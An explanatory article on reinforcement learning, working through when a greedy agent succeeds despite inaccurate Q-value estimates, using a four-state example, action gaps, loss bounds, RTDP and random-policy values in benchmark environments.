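# Can a reinforcement-learning agent succeed while its value estimates are wrong?

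## What are Q-values, and what does it mean for them to be wrong?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Many agents keep numerical estimates of how good each action would be in each situation, and take the action with the highest estimate. These estimates are called Q-values.

An agent can complete its task every time and still have inaccurate Q-values. A possible early example is TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro wrote in the early 1990s, which played with exceptional skill. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) remark that it might choose very badly on boards that never come up against expert opponents, and that those boards could make up a large fraction of the game. They offered this as a possibility, not a measurement. Backgammon has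 about 10²⁰ positions, far too many for anyone to compute the true value of each and compare it with the program's estimate, but with four positions the comparison takes a few minutes by hand.

### States, rewards and returns

At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward (a single number, possibly negative) and arrives in the next state. The state has to include everything about the past that still affects what comes next. One camera image usually isn't enough, as Farahmand points out in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), because it doesn't show whether a robot is moving forward or backward. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and it may involve chance.

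Many tasks break up into episodes, each of which runs from a start to a terminal state such as checkmate. The return is the total reward that the agent collects from a given step until the episode ends:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. At γ = 0 only the next reward matters, and at γ = 1 every reward counts in full. Setting γ = 1 is safe only if episodes end, because otherwise the sum of rewards may grow without limit.

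The Q-value Qπ(s, a) is the expected return when an agent takes action a in state s and follows policy π from then on. An action's value therefore depends on how the agent acts afterwards, and overlooking this causes a good deal of confusion. Sutton and Barto illustrate the point with a hole of golf in which each stroke earns a reward of −1. A player who uses only the putter needs six strokes from the tee, so starting with the putter and continuing with it is worth −6. Starting with the driver and then choosing the best club each time takes two drives and a putt, which is worth −3. If the player used only the putter after the first drive, the value of that drive would be different again.

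The optimal Q-values, Q*, are the Q-values when the agent acts as well as possible after the given action. Several optimal policies may exist, but they all share the same Q*. The greedy action in a state is the one with the highest estimated Q-value. If the estimates equal Q*, the greedy action is optimal in every state, and the agent can find it without looking ahead or knowing how its environment works.

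Q* satisfies a consistency condition, the Bellman optimality equation:

Q*(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, a′ ranges over the actions available in s′, and E is the average over any randomness. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Each state-action pair has its own equation, and anyone who knows the rewards and transitions of a small world can solve all the equations together.

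### How an agent learns its Q-values

An agent usually does not know the rewards and transitions in advance. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, turns the Bellman optimality equation into a rule for learning from experience. After each step the agent adjusts one estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The sum r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) is the target. The whole bracket is the difference between the target and the old estimate, and the step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that difference the agent closes. If s′ is terminal, nothing can follow, so the maximum counts as 0 and the target is just the reward. Otherwise the target contains another estimate, which may itself be wrong. Updating one estimate towards another is called bootstrapping.

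The rule learns from the agent's actions. A common way to choose them, called ε-greedy, is to take the greedy action most of the time and a random one with a small probability ε. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the estimates converge to Q* with probability 1 if the rewards are bounded, the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, a table stores the values, and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. The random actions matter because of this last condition, which no real training run meets exactly. They acknowledged that the condition is strong, but said that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker one in the stochastic setting of their theorem.

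A Q-table has one entry for each pair of state and action, and changing one entry leaves the others unchanged. Jeen explains in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that, for large problems, a neural network replaces the table. A single set of parameters then produces all the Q-values, and training reduces the squared difference between the network's output and the Q-learning target. Because the parameters are shared, correcting the estimate for one state also shifts the estimates for others, including states the agent has never seen. Actor-critic methods use two sets of parameters, one for the actor, which is the policy and picks actions, and one for the critic, which estimates values. Training pushes the actor towards actions that the critic scores highly. In some of these methods, according to Greydanus and Olah in *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning* (2019), the value estimates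 serve to reduce noise in learning. An actor that runs on its own after training no longer uses its critic, so the critic's errors can affect its behaviour only through what the actor has already learned.

### A world with four states

An example environment has states A, B, C and D, plus two terminal states, a goal and a pit. Every move gives a reward of −1. Reaching the goal adds 10 to that reward, and falling into the pit subtracts 10. Rewards are not discounted, and the environment is deterministic. In A, B and C, the agent can move "forward" or to the "side". "Forward" leads from A to B, from B to C, and from C to the goal, while "side" always leads to D. In D, the agent can "return" to B or "drop" into the pit. Episodes start in A.

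We can calculate the optimal Q-values by working backwards from the end. Each move gives a reward of −1. Moving forward from C also earns 10, so it is worth 9. Moving forward from B leads to C, where the best action is worth 9, so it is worth 8. In the same way, moving forward from A is worth 7. In D, dropping into the pit adds a penalty of 10, so it is worth −11, while returning leads to B, where the best action is worth 8, so it is worth 7. Moving sideways from A, B or C leads to D, where the best action is worth 7, so it is worth 6.

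Q* is finite even though there is no discounting. An agent could move back and forth between B and D forever, but each round trip lowers its total reward by 2. Its total would fall without limit, so no optimal policy does this.

Now suppose that training has produced the estimates in the right-hand column.

| State | Action | Leads to | Q* | Learned estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | forward | B | 7 | 7 |
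| A | side | D | 6 | 0 |
| B | forward | C | 8 | 8 |
| B | side | D | 6 | 0 |
| C | forward | goal | 9 | 9 |
| C | side | D | 6 | 0 |
| D | return | B | 7 | 1 |
| D | drop | pit | −11 | 2 |

Five of the eight estimates are wrong, but the agent still reaches the goal from A every time because forward has the higher estimate in A, B and C. If it starts in D, it chooses the action with an estimate of 2 over the one with an estimate of 1, and falls into the pit.

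Ordinary Q-learning can produce a table like this, since Watkins and Dayan's theorem allows any initial estimates. In one example, the forward entries all start at 5, the side entries at 0, return at 1 and drop at 2. The step size is 1, and the agent always takes the greedy action. After one episode the forward entries are 4, 4 and 9. After the second they are 3, 8 and 9, and after the third they are 7, 8 and 9 and no longer change. Forward was the greedy action at every step, so the agent never tried side and never saw D, and the five wrong entries still have their initial values.

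### Three ways for an estimate to be wrong

In the simplest sense, the learned table is wrong because it is far from Q*. The side entries and return are each 6 too low, and drop is 13 too high. Q* is the natural standard for Q-learning because the algorithm is designed to find it. Q* measures what the agent could get if it acted optimally from then on.

But this agent does not act well from then on, because its own greedy policy drops into the pit whenever it is in D. Suppose something makes it go sideways from A once, after which it follows its own policy. It loses 1 for the move to D and another 11 by dropping. Going sideways from A is therefore worth 6 under Q* and −12 under the agent's own policy. The learned estimate of 0 is 6 too low against Q* and 12 too high against the agent's policy, so speaking of "the error" in it is close to meaningless without saying which value counts as the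 true one.

The two standards agree on the usual path. Forward is worth 7, 8 and 9 by either standard, because the agent does go on to the goal. They also agree that return is worth 7, since it leads back to B, and that drop is worth −11. Only the three side entries differ, and they differ because the greedy action in D is not optimal. If it were, the agent's policy would be optimal everywhere and its Q-values would be Q*.

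Watkins and Dayan noted a similar mismatch early in learning, when the Q-values may not accurately reflect the policy they implicitly define. The learned table shows that the mismatch can also remain after learning ends, in entries that learning never updated.

How to read a published accuracy check depends on which standard it uses. A Monte Carlo estimate averages the returns from running a policy many times from one state, and it converges to the value of that policy. *Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and its Neighborhood* (2025) compared its critic's output with "true" Q-values from Monte Carlo runs on simulated walking and hopping robots, and found that the difference shrank over training. These values are true of the policy used in the runs. They match Q* only if that policy is optimal from there on, so agreement with them does not show how much better the robot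 could have done.

Estimates can also put actions in the wrong order. A greedy agent uses its Q-values only to compare actions within a state, so its behaviour depends on which value is largest. Subtracting 100 from every entry of Q* makes each one wrong by 100, but the greedy action is still optimal in all four states. If two actions are worth 5.1 and 5.0 and their estimates are swapped, each estimate is off by only 0.1, but the agent picks the worse action. It loses little value by doing so because the action gap, the difference in Q* between the best and second-best actions, is small. In the learned table, the order is right in A, B and C, even though the side entries there are badly off, and wrong only in D.

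*MASTARS* (2026) presents a method that generates extra training data for teams of agents. One experiment randomly changed each value estimate by up to 20% of its size while the method was choosing subgoals. Scores dropped a little but stayed between 34.50 and 35.40, compared with 30.56 for training on the original data alone. The paper concludes that estimates need to preserve order, which is reasonable, though the reported scores don't separate the effect of order from that of size. This noise can reverse two positive values only if the larger is less than 1.5 times the smaller, so it mostly reorders options whose values were already close and could never rank an option valued at −11 above one valued at 7.

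### Untaken actions and off-path states

People often say that an agent's values are unreliable "off the optimal trajectory". This can refer to two situations, both of which occur in the four-state world.

Side is an untaken action in A, B and C because the agent visits those states in every episode and could go sideways there, but never does. It still uses its estimates for side. Each time it is in A, it compares its estimate of 7 for the action it takes with its estimate of 0 for side, and if the 0 were an 8, it would go sideways. An estimate for an untaken action can therefore be very wrong without changing the agent's path, as long as it stays below the estimate for the action the agent takes.

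D is an off-path state, meaning the agent never enters it when it starts in A and acts normally. The two estimates stored there therefore have no effect on how it reaches the goal. If the estimate for drop were set to a million with learning switched off, every episode from A would run exactly as before. With learning switched on, D's estimates can affect the agent's behavior through bootstrapping. If the agent tried side from A once, with a step size of 1, the update would copy that million, minus 1, into A's estimate for side. On its next visit to A, the agent would choose side because of that estimate and go to D.

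Greydanus and Olah write that Q-learning prunes all but the highest-valued paths, and that the agent needs to attend only to the remaining paths because it will follow them at test time. This is true for an agent that always starts in A and always gets the move it chose, but the argument doesn't cover an episode that begins in D.

The word "optimal" in the phrase can mislead, because the agent's usual path, meaning the states it visits when it acts normally from its normal start, may not be the optimal one. The two paths are the same in the four-state world, but they can differ elsewhere. Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, trained agents on a five-by-five grid with a goal worth 10 and two pits. In one variant, a pit gave a reward of 5 instead of −10. Heading for the goal was still better, worth 6.38 from the start against about 4.0 for a pit, but in all ten training runs the agent settled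 on walking into a pit. The later part of the optimal route was therefore off those agents' usual path.

In the ordinary version of the same grid, where the penalty for a pit is 10, Jueng compared the true optimal values with those Q-learning had learned after 50,000 episodes with a 30% exploration rate. The greedy action was optimal in 98.5% of the non-terminal states on average. Because the grid is so small, this means the greedy action was wrong in at most one state per run. These errors were all in rarely visited cells far from the start.

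## Which values must be right for the agent to succeed?

The agent in the four-state world reaches the goal because it ranks forward above side in states A, B and C. The same reasoning applies to much larger worlds.

### Ranking along the path

In any deterministic world, a greedy agent gets the best possible return from its start state if an optimal action has the highest estimate in every state it visits. Each action it takes is then optimal, so the best return is still achievable from the next state, and this holds at every step to the end. The estimates can be wrong by any amount as long as an optimal action still ranks highest in each visited state, and the estimates for states the agent doesn't visit don't matter.

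This assumes that the episode eventually ends. If moves carry no penalty and rewards aren't discounted, an agent can walk in circles forever while every move counts as optimal, because the goal stays just as reachable and worth just as much. A penalty of 1 per move prevents this. Each optimal move that doesn't end the episode then leads to a state whose value is 1 higher (7, 8 and 9 in A, B and C), and in a finite world the values can't keep rising. Discounting also works if the goal carries a positive reward, since delaying the reward makes it worth less.

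An agent can complete the task without getting the best return. An agent that went sideways from A and then returned from D to B would still reach the goal, with a return of 6 instead of 7. A success rate of 100% therefore shows only that the top-ranked actions eventually lead to the goal, not that the best action ranks first at every state along the path.

Adding the same amount to every estimate in a state doesn't change the agent's choice there, and the amount can differ from state to state. We could add 1,000 to both estimates in A and subtract 50 from both in B. More generally, *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Shan and colleagues, 2026) points out that applying any strictly increasing function to the estimates doesn't change which action ranks highest. Each state can have its own function, so we could double the estimates in A and cube those in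 B.

However, a change that treats two actions in the same state differently can alter which one ranks higher. Adding 2 to every side entry in Q* raises the value of side to 8 in every state. This is higher than the value of forward in A (7), equal to it in B (8) and lower than it in C (9).

Agents that store one value per state, instead of one per action, have less room for error in those values. Such an agent looks one move ahead and compares the states it could move to, so raising the value of one state can change what the agent does in neighbouring states. Baxter and Bartlett write in *Reinforcement Learning in POMDP's via Direct Gradient Ascent*, an older paper posted online in 2025, that only the relative ordering of the successor states matters for a greedy policy of this kind.

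### The action gap

The action gap, which is the right action's value minus the wrong action's, determines how large the errors in the estimates can be without changing the ranking. It is 7 − 6 = 1 in A, 8 − 6 = 2 in B and 9 − 6 = 3 in C. In D, where the wrong action leads into the pit, it is 7 − (−11) = 18.

Farahmand's *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* (2011) used this quantity to explain why practitioners often saw agents perform almost optimally while their estimated values were still far from the optimal ones. In a state with two actions, the greedy action is optimal once the error in each estimate is less than half the gap, and more accurate estimates don't change the agent's choice there. The limit is half the gap because one action's value can be underestimated while the other's is overestimated. In A, if forward is 0.5 too low and side is 0.5 too high, both estimates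 are 6.5. Errors below 0.5 in A, 1 in B and 1.5 in C therefore guarantee that the agent takes the route to the goal.

The agent can still succeed when errors exceed the guaranteed margin. In the learned table, the value of side in A is 6 too low, twelve times that margin, but this error only widens the gap between side and forward.

A transformation that preserves the ranking can still make it more fragile. If we divide every value by 100, the agent behaves as before, but the gap in A shrinks to 0.01 and an error of 0.005 is enough to close it. Lin and colleagues trained agents with a method that deliberately pushes down the values of actions missing from the training data. A moderate push raised the success rate, but a stronger one lowered it again. They suspect that the stronger push also squeezed the values together, so that the critic distinguished good actions from bad ones less reliably.

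### Too high and too low

Whether an error matters depends on its direction as well as its size. Suppose the agent calculates the value of side from v, its estimate for the best action in D, as Q-learning does when it bootstraps. It then values side at v − 1. In A, forward is worth 7, so the agent leaves its path only if v is above 8. The true value of the best action in D is 7, so the estimate can be too high by up to 1, or too low by any amount, without changing the agent's path.

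What happens above 8 depends on which action in D has the inflated estimate. If it is drop, the agent goes from A to D and straight into the pit, for a return of −12. If it is return, and the estimates stay fixed, there are three cases:

| Estimated value of D | Behaviour from A | Return |
|---|---|---|
| below 8 | A, B, C, goal | 7 |
| between 8 and 9 | A, D, B, C, goal | 6 |
| above 9 | A, then D and B in turn, forever | falls without limit |

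The last case arises because forward is worth 8 in B. When the agent estimates that D is worth more than 9, it chooses side over forward in B as well and never gets to C.

Overestimating an alternative or underestimating the best action can lead the agent to choose wrongly. In A, overestimating forward does not affect the route, but an estimate below 6 would make side look better. If the agent is still learning, an overestimate that draws it to D also gives it a chance to correct the error, whereas an underestimate that keeps it away does not.

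### Learning rules that don't aim for Q*

If only the ranking of actions matters, a learning rule doesn't have to produce Q*. In *Increasing the Action Gap*, Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015) worked out how far a rule can depart from Q* and still find optimal behaviour.

"Increasing the Action Gap" begins with a reason to want action values other than Q*. In its example, an agent can eat cake for a reward of 1, with a 50% chance of ending up in a bad state permanently, or abstain for a reward of 0. Abstaining is better by a small amount ε. Under Q*, the value of eating is the value of eating once and abstaining from then on. But an agent that ranks eating first will eat every time, and it loses ε/(1 − γ/2), or nearly 2ε when γ is close to 1. The gap in Q* therefore understates the loss from a permanently wrong ranking, and it is so small that a slight error in the estimates can reverse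 the ranking.

Their rules are operators, meaning rules that turn one complete table of Q-values into another. The standard one is the Bellman operator T, which replaces each entry with the right-hand side of the Bellman optimality equation, worked out from the current table Q. The new table is called TQ. Applying T again and again leads to Q*. Advantage learning, which Leemon Baird proposed in 1999 and Bellemare and colleagues rewrote in a new form, subtracts a penalty:

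T′Q(s, a) = TQ(s, a) − α [ V(s) − Q(s, a) ]

Here V(s) is the highest Q-value in state s, and α is at least 0 and less than 1. The bracketed term is zero for the greedy action, so that action's value is unaffected. Every other action's value falls by α times the gap between V(s) and that action's Q-value.

With α = 0.5 in the four-state world, this rule leaves the following table of values unchanged. Forward is still worth 7, 8 and 9, and return is still worth 7, but side is worth 5 in A, 4 in B and 3 in C, instead of 6 in all three, and drop is worth −29 instead of −11. For side in A, the Bellman operator gives −1 + 7 = 6, and the rule subtracts α times the gap between side and the best action, which is 0.5 × (7 − 5) = 1, leaving 5. Advantage learning divides each gap by 1 − α, so here all the gaps double.

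Advantage learning is one member of a large family. Bellemare and colleagues proved, for discounted problems and values stored exactly, that a rule T′ finds optimal behaviour if it meets two conditions for every table, state and action:

T′Q(s, a) ≤ TQ(s, a)

T′Q(s, a) ≥ TQ(s, a) − α [ V(s) − Q(s, a) ]

The rule may lower an action's value below what the Bellman operator would give, but by no more than a share α of the gap between that action's current value and the highest current value in the same state. Any such rule is "optimality-preserving", meaning the highest value in each state converges to the true optimal value and the values of suboptimal actions stay below it. It is also "gap-increasing", meaning the gaps between the highest value and the others end up at least as large as in Q*. The values of suboptimal actions may converge to something other than Q*, or not converge.

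The "lazy" operator updates an entry only when doing so would affect the greedy policy, so it can stop at many different tables. In the four-state world with α = 0.9, once the other values are right, it leaves the value of the action "side" unchanged if it is anywhere from −3 to 6 in state A, −12 to 6 in B, or −21 to 6 in C. The three zeros in the learned table all lie within these ranges, so the operator would never correct them.

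In 2015, Bellemare and colleagues also tested the idea on 60 Atari games, changing only the learning rule of DQN, a program that learns Q-values with a neural network. Advantage learning scored significantly higher than the original rule on 37 games and significantly lower on one. On a recorded episode of Space Invaders, the action gaps were much larger, as intended, but the value estimates were also lower, and the researchers judged them more realistic. The cause of the improvement is therefore hard to identify, because the new rule may have helped partly by reducing the overestimation that the maximum in the Bellman operator causes.

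More recently, Lin and colleagues used a critic only to rank actions in offline learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience. In this setting, the usual actor-critic training can push the actor towards actions that the data don't cover and the critic overestimates. Lin and colleagues instead trained the actor only to imitate the data. When the agent had to act, the actor proposed several actions and the agent took the one the critic rated highest. With the critic from IQL, a widely used method, this raised the average success rate over 30 simulated goal-reaching tasks from 47.89% to 68.49%. A plain Q-learning critic, which has no protection against overestimating unfamiliar actions, did even better in most environments. They conclude that the critic needs accurate relative values only among the proposed actions. The success rates fit that conclusion, although part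 of the gain may come from keeping the actor close to the data.

### What a wrong choice costs

When the agent ranks a worse action first, we can calculate exactly how much value it loses. Let V*(s) be the highest Q* value in state s. If the agent takes action a in s once and acts optimally afterwards, it loses V*(s) − Q*(s, a). This shortfall is zero when a is optimal.

The performance difference lemma says that the agent's total loss is the sum of its shortfalls, discounted and averaged over the states that the agent itself visits:

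V*(s₀) − Vπ(s₀) = E[ Σ γᵗ ( V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ) ) ]

Vπ(s₀) is the expected return of the agent's policy π from the start s₀, and the sum runs over the steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The derivation takes three steps:

1. By the definition of Q*, Q*(sₜ, aₜ) is the expected value of rₜ₊₁ + γV*(sₜ₊₁), so on average each shortfall equals V*(sₜ) − rₜ₊₁ − γV*(sₜ₊₁).
2. In the discounted sum, the term −γV*(s₁) from the first step cancels the term +γV*(s₁) from the next, and the same happens at every later step.
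3. What remains is V*(s₀) minus the discounted rewards. A last term, γᵀV*(s_T), is zero if the episode has ended by step T, and otherwise shrinks to nothing as T grows if γ is below 1.

The average of the discounted rewards is Vπ(s₀), which gives the result.

We can test the lemma on the four-state world. An agent that goes sideways from A and then drops into the pit has shortfalls of 1 in A and 18 in D. Its loss is therefore 19, and subtracting that from the optimal return of 7 gives −12, the return it gets. If it goes back from D instead, its only shortfall is the 1 in A, and its return is 6. The agent with the learned table ranks the wrong action first in D, which could lose it 18 there, but it loses nothing when it starts from A because it never reaches D.

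The lemma also holds when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose that moving forward from A led to D 10% of the time. The agent with the learned table would then lose 0.1 × 18 = 1.8 on average, and all the loss would come from one in ten episodes.

The usual reference for the lemma is Kakade and Langford (2002), *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. The general version, which the course note *Performance Difference Lemma* derives by repeating one step of the recursion, compares any two policies using advantages. An action's advantage is its Q-value under a policy minus the state's value under the same policy. If that policy is optimal, the advantage is the shortfall with its sign reversed. The lemma uses advantages at the states visited by the policy being evaluated, calculated from the values of the policy it is compared with, so errors in states the agent never visits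 have no effect on the result.

### The worst case

The lemma leads directly to a limit on the damage that value errors can do. Suppose every estimate is within ε of Q*. Let a* be an optimal action in some state and a the agent's greedy action, and write Q̂ for the estimates. Then:

Q*(s, a*) ≤ Q̂(s, a*) + ε ≤ Q̂(s, a) + ε ≤ Q*(s, a) + 2ε

The middle step holds because action a has the highest estimated value. The shortfall is therefore at most 2ε in any state. Summing 2ε over all steps, with weights 1, γ, γ² and so on, gives a total loss of at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

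Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved this bound by a different route. They also proved a slightly tighter bound, 2γε/(1 − γ), for agents that store state values. The extra γ appears because such an agent, if it knows the rewards, makes errors only about the next state, whose value it discounts by γ. Kakade and Langford quote the same expression as the most an agent's policy can worsen when the agent switches to acting greedily on approximate values of that policy.

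The worst case can happen. Suppose a world has one state and two actions, both of which lead back to that state. The first gives a reward of 0.2 and the second gives none. With γ = 0.99, their optimal values are 20 and 19.8. If the first estimate is 0.1 too low and the second is 0.1 too high, both are 19.9. An agent that breaks the tie by always choosing the second action earns 0 instead of 20. Errors of about half a percent therefore produce a loss of exactly 2 × 0.1/0.01. Baxter and Bartlett likewise note that in some problems an accurate approximation of state values leads to a bad greedy policy when the discount factor is close to 1.

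In that example, the errors in the two estimates point in harmful directions, the gap is just small enough for them to close, and the agent faces the same bad comparison at every step. Usually most of these conditions don't hold. In the learned table, the largest error is 13, for drop. That world has no discounting, so the formula doesn't apply, but the argument still limits the loss to 2 × 13 = 26 per step, or 78 over the three steps from A to the goal. The actual loss is zero because the error of 13 is in a state the agent never visits, and the errors in the states it does visit all make the right action look better by comparison.

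Baxter and Bartlett object to using the bound as a reason to train approximate values. Most training methods reduce the average squared error, while the bound depends on the largest error anywhere. In many practical problems, even the best available approximation has such a large maximum error that the bound is useless. They add that a set of approximate value functions may include one whose greedy policy is optimal even if none of them is accurate.

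Small errors everywhere limit the loss, but large errors don't imply a large loss, because the bound is only an upper limit. Even this limit is hard to compute, since ε depends on the unknown Q*. Singh and Yee mention that if one round of Bellman updates changes no value by more than δ, then ε is at most δ/(1 − γ). Using δ instead of ε adds a second factor of 1/(1 − γ) to the bound, so at γ = 0.99 the limit on the loss becomes 20,000δ.

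Singh and Yee warn that a small loss may not mean the agent is close to succeeding in the ordinary sense. Suppose a goal twenty moves away gives a reward of 10, there are no other rewards, and γ is 0.5. The goal is then worth only about 0.00002 at the start, so an agent that never reaches it has almost no loss.

Farahmand tightened the bound by taking the gaps into account. His assumption is that small gaps are rare: among the states the optimal policy visits, weighted by how often it visits them, the share with a gap above 0 but no larger than t is at most c·t^ζ. A larger ζ means fewer close calls. For problems with two actions, he proved:

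loss ≤ 2^(1+ζ) · c · C · ε^(1+ζ)

If ζ = 0, the assumption rules nothing out, and the bound on the loss shrinks in proportion to the error, as before. If ζ = 1, halving the error cuts the bound to a quarter. The factor C measures how far other policies can stray from the states that the optimal policy visits. It is infinite if they can reach states the optimal policy never does, such as D, so the theorem gives no useful bound in the four-state world. The theorem does match what he found in a chain of 500 states with γ = 0.95. Over k iterations, the largest value error fell roughly as γᵏ, but the loss fell as about γ^(1.85k). At those rates, fifty iterations reduce the error to about 8% of its starting size and the loss to less than 1%.

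### Optimal behaviour without all the values

Real-time dynamic programming (RTDP), introduced by Barto, Bradtke and Singh in 1995, is designed to find optimal behaviour from a given start while leaving other values unsettled. The agent knows the rewards and transitions, stores one value per state, and runs repeated trials from the start. In each state it looks one move ahead and calculates the value of every action from the stored values of the next states. It then stores the highest result as the current state's new value and takes the action that produced it.

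Bonet and Geffner's *Solving Stochastic Shortest-Path Problems with RTDP* gives conditions under which the trials eventually follow optimal paths. Some policy must reach the goal with certainty from every state, every move must have a positive cost, and the starting values must never overestimate the cost of reaching the goal. In terms of rewards, the starting values must never underestimate what is achievable. The condition on costs excludes the endless free loops described earlier. The four-state world meets this condition if we subtract 10 from the reward for ending an episode, whether in the goal or the pit. This doesn't change which route is best.

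Here is what happens in that world, with its original rewards, if every state starts at 10 and the agent breaks ties in favour of forward:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| After trial 1 (A, B, C, goal) | 9 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| After trial 2 (A, D, B, C, goal) | 9 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| After trial 3 (A, B, C, goal) | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| True optimal values | 7 | 8 | 9 | 7 |

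In the second trial, D's estimated value is still high enough that the agent tries it. The visit lowers the estimate to 8, which is too low for the agent to choose D over A again. The estimate therefore stays at 8, 1 too high. If it had started at 7.5, the agent would never have visited D.

The method is safe because its value estimates stay optimistic, meaning at least as high as the true values. An update that uses only optimistic values produces another optimistic value. Once the values along the agent's route are exact, no alternative has a higher estimate than the route. Because those estimates are optimistic, no alternative can be better, and the agent doesn't need an accurate estimate of how much worse each one is.

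Pessimistic starting values do not protect the agent in this way. Suppose A had a third action that ended the episode at once with a reward of 5, and the value estimates for B and D both started at 3. Forward and side would each look worth 2. The agent would take the 5 in every trial and never discover that forward is worth 7.

Bonet and Geffner call the states that an optimal policy can reach from the start the relevant states. Here those are A, B, C and the goal. The original algorithm only approaches the solution over unlimited trials, so Bonet and Geffner added a test for when to stop. They proved that, with a small enough tolerance, the resulting policy is optimal from the start and the values of all relevant states are within the tolerance of the true ones. The theorem does not guarantee accurate values for other states.

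In the early 2000s, researchers tested real-time dynamic programming (RTDP) on simulated racetracks, where a car with momentum has to reach a finish line and its controls fail 10% of the time. They compared it with value iteration, which repeatedly applies the Bellman update to every state. On the second of three tracks, RTDP was about ten times faster and needed about a hundredth as many updates. On the third, their computer couldn't handle value iteration over the full set of states. Even when they restricted value iteration to states the car could reach by some sequence of actions, of which the third track had 172,216, RTDP needed fewer updates on every track.

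## Can the values of a random policy pick the best actions?

An agent that picks every action at random is usually hopeless at its task. Its Q-values are also poor estimates of Q*, because they assume that it will go on acting at random. They can still rank the best action first in every state, and in the four-state world they do:

| State | Action | Q* | Random policy's Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
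| A | forward | 7 | −6.6 |
| A | side | 6 | −9.8 |
| B | forward | 8 | −1.4 |
| B | side | 6 | −9.8 |
| C | forward | 9 | 9 |
| C | side | 6 | −9.8 |
| D | return | 7 | −6.6 |
| D | drop | −11 | −11 |

We get the right-hand column by replacing the maximum in the Bellman optimality equation with an average over the next state's actions, then solving the equations together. Six of the eight values underestimate Q* by 9.4 to 15.8. The other two are correct because they belong to moves that end the episode, so later random actions can't affect them. Yet an agent that acts greedily on this column takes the best route from every state, including D, where the agent with the learned table falls into the pit.

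The values of a random policy don't pick the best actions in every world. Acting greedily on the exact Q-values of any policy gives a policy at least as good as the original, but the result may be far from optimal. If A also had an action that ended the episode immediately with a reward of 5, the agent would choose it over Forward. Forward would still have a value of −6.6, because an agent that moves at random after reaching B often ends up in the pit.

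### 155 benchmark worlds

In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) checked how often the values of a random policy are good enough to pick the best actions in environments commonly used to test learning algorithms. Their dataset, BRIDGE, contains 155 deterministic environments: 67 Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen video games, and 33 small MiniGrid gridworlds. The researchers used a program to record where every action leads and what reward it earns in every state, so they could calculate exact Q-values. The largest environments have tens of millions of states. Episodes last between 10 and 200 steps, and the researchers shortened them in some environments to keep the number of states manageable.

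In 104 of the 155 worlds, acting greedily on the random policy's Q-values gave the best possible return from the start. Laidlaw and colleagues also trained PPO, a popular actor-critic algorithm, for five million steps in each world:

| | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy on random-policy values is optimal | 80 | 24 |
| Greedy on random-policy values is not optimal | 15 | 36 |

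PPO succeeded in 77% of the worlds where the random policy's values were good enough to pick the best actions, and in 29% of the others. This correlation across worlds doesn't mean that PPO's critic learns the random policy's values, since PPO's policy changes throughout training and the critic has to estimate the values of that changing policy.

In the 15 worlds where PPO succeeded without this property, a few steps of lookahead on the random policy's values also gave optimal behaviour. Each step is one Bellman update, which uses the maximum over next actions instead of the average. In the four-state world with the extra action worth 5, one update raises the value of forward in A from −6.6 to −2.4. A second raises it to 7, so the agent no longer takes the extra action.

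### How many random episodes it takes

PPO failed in 24 worlds where exact random-policy values would have been enough. An agent has to estimate those values from experience, however, and this can take an enormous number of episodes. Laidlaw and colleagues analysed the cost with a simple algorithm, Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP). Its basic version works like this:

1. Try each possible first action in m episodes, acting at random after it until the episode ends.
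2. Average the returns for each action, and keep the action with the highest average.
3. Replay the actions kept so far to reach the next state, and choose the next action in the same way.

Replaying works because the worlds are deterministic. To look further ahead, GORP can try every sequence of k actions instead of each action individually, and keep the first action of the best sequence.

Suppose there are A actions and episodes last T steps. GORP makes T choices, tries Aᵏ sequences for each choice, and runs m episodes of T steps for each sequence. The total is

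T² · Aᵏ · m = T² · A^(k + log_A m)

The effective horizon, H, is the smallest value of the exponent k + log_A m that gives GORP at least a 50% chance of finding an optimal policy. In the hardest deterministic worlds, any algorithm needs about T · Aᵀ/2 steps, so the exponent is T, the full length of the episode. Worlds where H is well below T are much easier.

If rewards are never negative and k = 1, the number of episodes m that GORP needs is at most a logarithmic factor times the largest value of

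Q · V* / Δ²

along the optimal paths. Q is the random policy's value for an action, V* is the optimal value of the state, and Δ is the action gap, measured here in the random policy's values instead of Q*. A small gap is expensive because GORP needs more episodes to tell the two actions apart.

Two of the paper's examples, worked out here for three actions and 20 steps, show how much this can vary. In the first, one exact sequence of 20 actions earns a reward of 1, and every other sequence earns nothing. The random policy's values rank the right first action highest, but that action's value is only 1/3¹⁹, or about one in 1.2 billion. GORP would need on the order of a billion episodes to detect the difference, so H is close to T. In the second, each correct action earns 1 until the agent makes a mistake, after which it earns nothing. The right first action is worth 20 under Q* and about 1.5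 under the random policy. Despite this large error, a few hundred episodes per action are enough to identify the right one, because the wrong actions are worth 0. Delaying all the rewards to the end of the episode makes no difference, because GORP's random episodes run to the end.

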